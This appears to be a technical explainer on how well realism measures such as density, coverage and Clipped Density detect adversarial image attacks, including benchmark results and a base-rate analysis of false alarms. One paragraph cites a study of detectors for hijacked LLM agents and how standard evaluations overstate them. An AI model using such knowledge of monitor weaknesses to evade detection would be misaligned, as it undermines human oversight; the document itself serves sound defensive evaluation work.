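Rescaling the images before adding the perturbation can also prevent clipping. Elsayed and colleagues rescaled their photographs to the range from 40 to 215 on a scale of 0 to 255, which left room for a perturbation of 32. This reduces contrast to 69% of the original, and faded images can score as closer to the data. The reference images therefore need the same rescaling, or it will introduce the error that the contrast-matched control is meant to catch.

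Testing a measure on natural changes shows whether it scores unfamiliar images as unrealistic. If it responds as strongly to a one-pixel shift as to an attack, it is measuring displacement rather than realism. Photographs from a new camera or hospital provide another test. Venkatesh and Steinbach suggest that density and coverage might also detect this kind of dataset shift. That would be valuable, but an alarm alone would then not show that anyone had attacked the system.

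### The 2025 sanity checks

Räisä and colleagues turned failures reported in earlier work into simple tests on synthetic data, mostly with 1,000 samples per set. They used these to test six pairs of measures, each with one measure of fidelity (how realistic the queries are) and one of diversity (how much of the real data the queries cover).

In one test, the real samples and the queries follow normal distributions that differ only in their means, and the queries' mean moves from one side of the real mean to the other. A measure passes if its score peaks where the means coincide and is at least 0.2 lower at both ends of this range. A stricter criterion also requires the score to be within 0.05 of 1 at the peak and within 0.05 of 0 at the ends.

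All twelve measures failed at least 12 of the 30 criteria. Density did best, with 18 passes, and coverage had 13. Three of the failures that all the measures shared are relevant to attacks:

- No measure reliably noticed a large difference in one dimension when many other dimensions matched. An attack on a few pixels would look like this.
- None reliably told rounded numbers from continuous ones. A measure may therefore miss that an attacked image contains fractional grey levels, which an ordinary image file cannot store.
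- None gave stable scores as both sets grew beyond 1,000 samples.

Räisä and colleagues reject absolute judgements based on these measures. They also warn that real data may combine several of the tested problems, so failing on one can make a measure unreliable even if it would handle the others.

The tests are deliberately artificial, and Räisä and colleagues accept that some will not matter for a given use. The pass counts are also approximate, so a difference of one or two passes between measures means little. When Salvy and colleagues reran the benchmark, seven results changed because its random seeds depended on a Python function that gives different values in each session. One of their own measures failed a criterion by scoring 0.947 when the minimum was 0.95.

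### Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage

Salvy and colleagues designed Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage to prevent a few samples from dominating the score. Clipped Density makes two changes to the count. First, no ball may be larger than the median ball. If rᵢ is the original radius of the ball around real sample i, the new radius is

$$R_i = \min\left(r_i,\ \text{median of all } r\right)$$

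Second, no query may score more than 1. If query j lies in cⱼ of the smaller balls, the raw score is

$$\text{raw score} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\min\left(\frac{c_j}{k},\ 1\right)$$

Capping each query's score at 1 fixes the problem in the earlier three-point example, where scores of 1.5, 1.5 and 0 averaged to a perfect 1. The capped scores are 1, 1 and 0, which average to 2/3, so the result now reflects the query that scored 0.

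Limiting the radius reduces the effect of outliers among the real samples. In the earlier example with real samples at 0, 1, 2, 4 and 9, the ball around 9 had a radius of 7 and contained a query at 12. With the radius limited to the median, which is 2, the ball ends at 11 and the query scores 0.

Both limits lower the score of real data as well. To correct for this, Salvy and colleagues score each real sample against the balls of the others in the same way, and divide:

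$$\text{Clipped Density} = \min\left(\frac{\text{raw score of the queries}}{\text{raw score of the real samples}},\ 1\right)$$

The division matters a lot. In the CIFAR-10 results, it raised one generator's raw score of 0.15 to a Clipped Density of 0.39, which implies that real images had a raw score of only about 0.38.

Clipped Coverage keeps the original balls but counts the queries in each one, up to k. If real sample i has qᵢ queries in its ball, the raw score is

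$$\text{raw score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min\left(\frac{q_i}{k},\ 1\right)$$

In the same example, with queries at 0.5, 1.5 and 12, three balls contain two queries and two contain one. The raw score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/5, or 0.8, while ordinary coverage is 1.

Even with a perfect set of queries, some balls will contain too few by chance. Salvy and colleagues therefore calculate the raw score they would expect if only m of the M queries came from the real distribution and the rest fell in no ball. They find the m that matches the observed score and report m/M. A result of 0.4 means the queries cover the data as well as a mixture of 40% real samples and 60% samples that fall in no ball. Clipped Density has a similar interpretation.

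This makes the scores much easier to read than ordinary density and coverage, but they do only slightly better on the 2025 benchmark. In the rerun by Salvy and colleagues, Clipped Density passed 19 criteria and density passed 17. By the benchmark's own rules, Clipped Coverage passed 14 and coverage passed 13. In a later paper, the same group reported 18 for Clipped Coverage, a count that appears to include four criteria they consider too strict or mistaken.

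Clipped Density still failed the sphere test. The cap limits scores that are too high but does not detect when a query is in the wrong place, so a query at the centre of a high-dimensional sphere would receive a perfect score of 1.

The group's 2026 method, GICDM, addresses this failure by correcting the distances before counting. It stretches the space around real samples in crowded regions and shrinks it in sparse ones until every real sample has the same average distance to its neighbours. It then gives each query its own scaling factor. If that factor differs too much from those of the query's real neighbours, the method treats the query as off the manifold and scores it 0. It makes this comparison at two neighbourhood sizes because a query in an empty centre can look normal by chance at a single size.

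With this correction, Clipped Density passed 23 criteria and Clipped Coverage passed 22 in the group's later count, up from 18 each. For CIFAR-10 generators in one modern embedding, the correlation between Clipped Density and people's errors in telling real images from generated ones rose from 0.82 to 0.95. These tests used generated images, so how well the method works on attacked images is an open question.

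### What a cap can hide

In the 2022 experiments on PathMNIST, the clearest sign of an attack was a density several times the clean value. Capping the score at 1 removes this signal. If each attacked tissue image lay in many ordinary balls, every image would still score 1 and the batch would look perfect.

The limit on the radius might fix the measure. If a few huge balls around unusual images caused the excess, shrinking them could bring the score close to 0, as it did for one CIFAR-10 generator. The published PathMNIST averages aren't enough to tell whether this would happen, because they don't include which balls the attacked images entered.

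Salvy and colleagues defend the cap on the grounds that they want to measure how well a generator matches all of the real data. Without the final cap, one ImageNet generator would have scored 1.62, which they attribute to its sampling only the densest regions. A perfect score is a reasonable upper limit for a generator, but any departure from the clean range is useful for detecting attacks. A detection report should therefore give each input's uncapped count next to the capped score, and values either above or below the clean range should raise an alarm.

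### False alarms when attacks are rare

Experiments usually contain about as many attacked images as clean ones, but a deployed classifier may receive very few attacked images. Suppose that a detector catches 90% of attacked images and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, and that 100,000 images arrive.

| Share of images under attack | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
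| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 900 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 990 | 52% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 999 | 92% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 99% |

The detector is equally good in every row. At one attack per 1,000 images, it would have to flag fewer than 0.1% of clean images for even half of its alarms to be real. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces this argument in computer security to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson, and finds that researchers still lack a clear idea of how low the false-alarm rate has to be.

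AUC, the usual summary of a detector, ignores how rare attacks are, so it does not show how many alarms will be false. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example from a different field, detecting attacks on AI agents. One detector had an AUC of 0.879. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, it raised 12 false alarms for every real one when 2% of the cases were attacks. If 0.1% of the cases were attacks, only 4 alarms in 1,000 would be real.

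The choice of clean cases mattered just as much. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless cases but 39% of difficult ones. Clean images for testing an image detector should therefore include the natural changes from the list of controls, not just more images from the original dataset.

Batch measures are also poorly suited to detecting rare attacks. If one image in 1,000 is attacked and the attacks arrive independently, about one in ten batches of 100 contains an attacked image, usually only one. Even an image with the boundary attack's average density on PathMNIST would raise the batch's density only from 0.83 to about 0.92. The 25% share of attacked images that Venkatesh and Steinbach consider detectable would almost never occur unless the attacker sent many images at once.

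*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting both precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of attacks caught), and computing AUC only over false-alarm rates that someone could handle in practice. It also advises developers of security systems to test them against attackers who know how they work. For a detector, that includes knowing which measure it uses.
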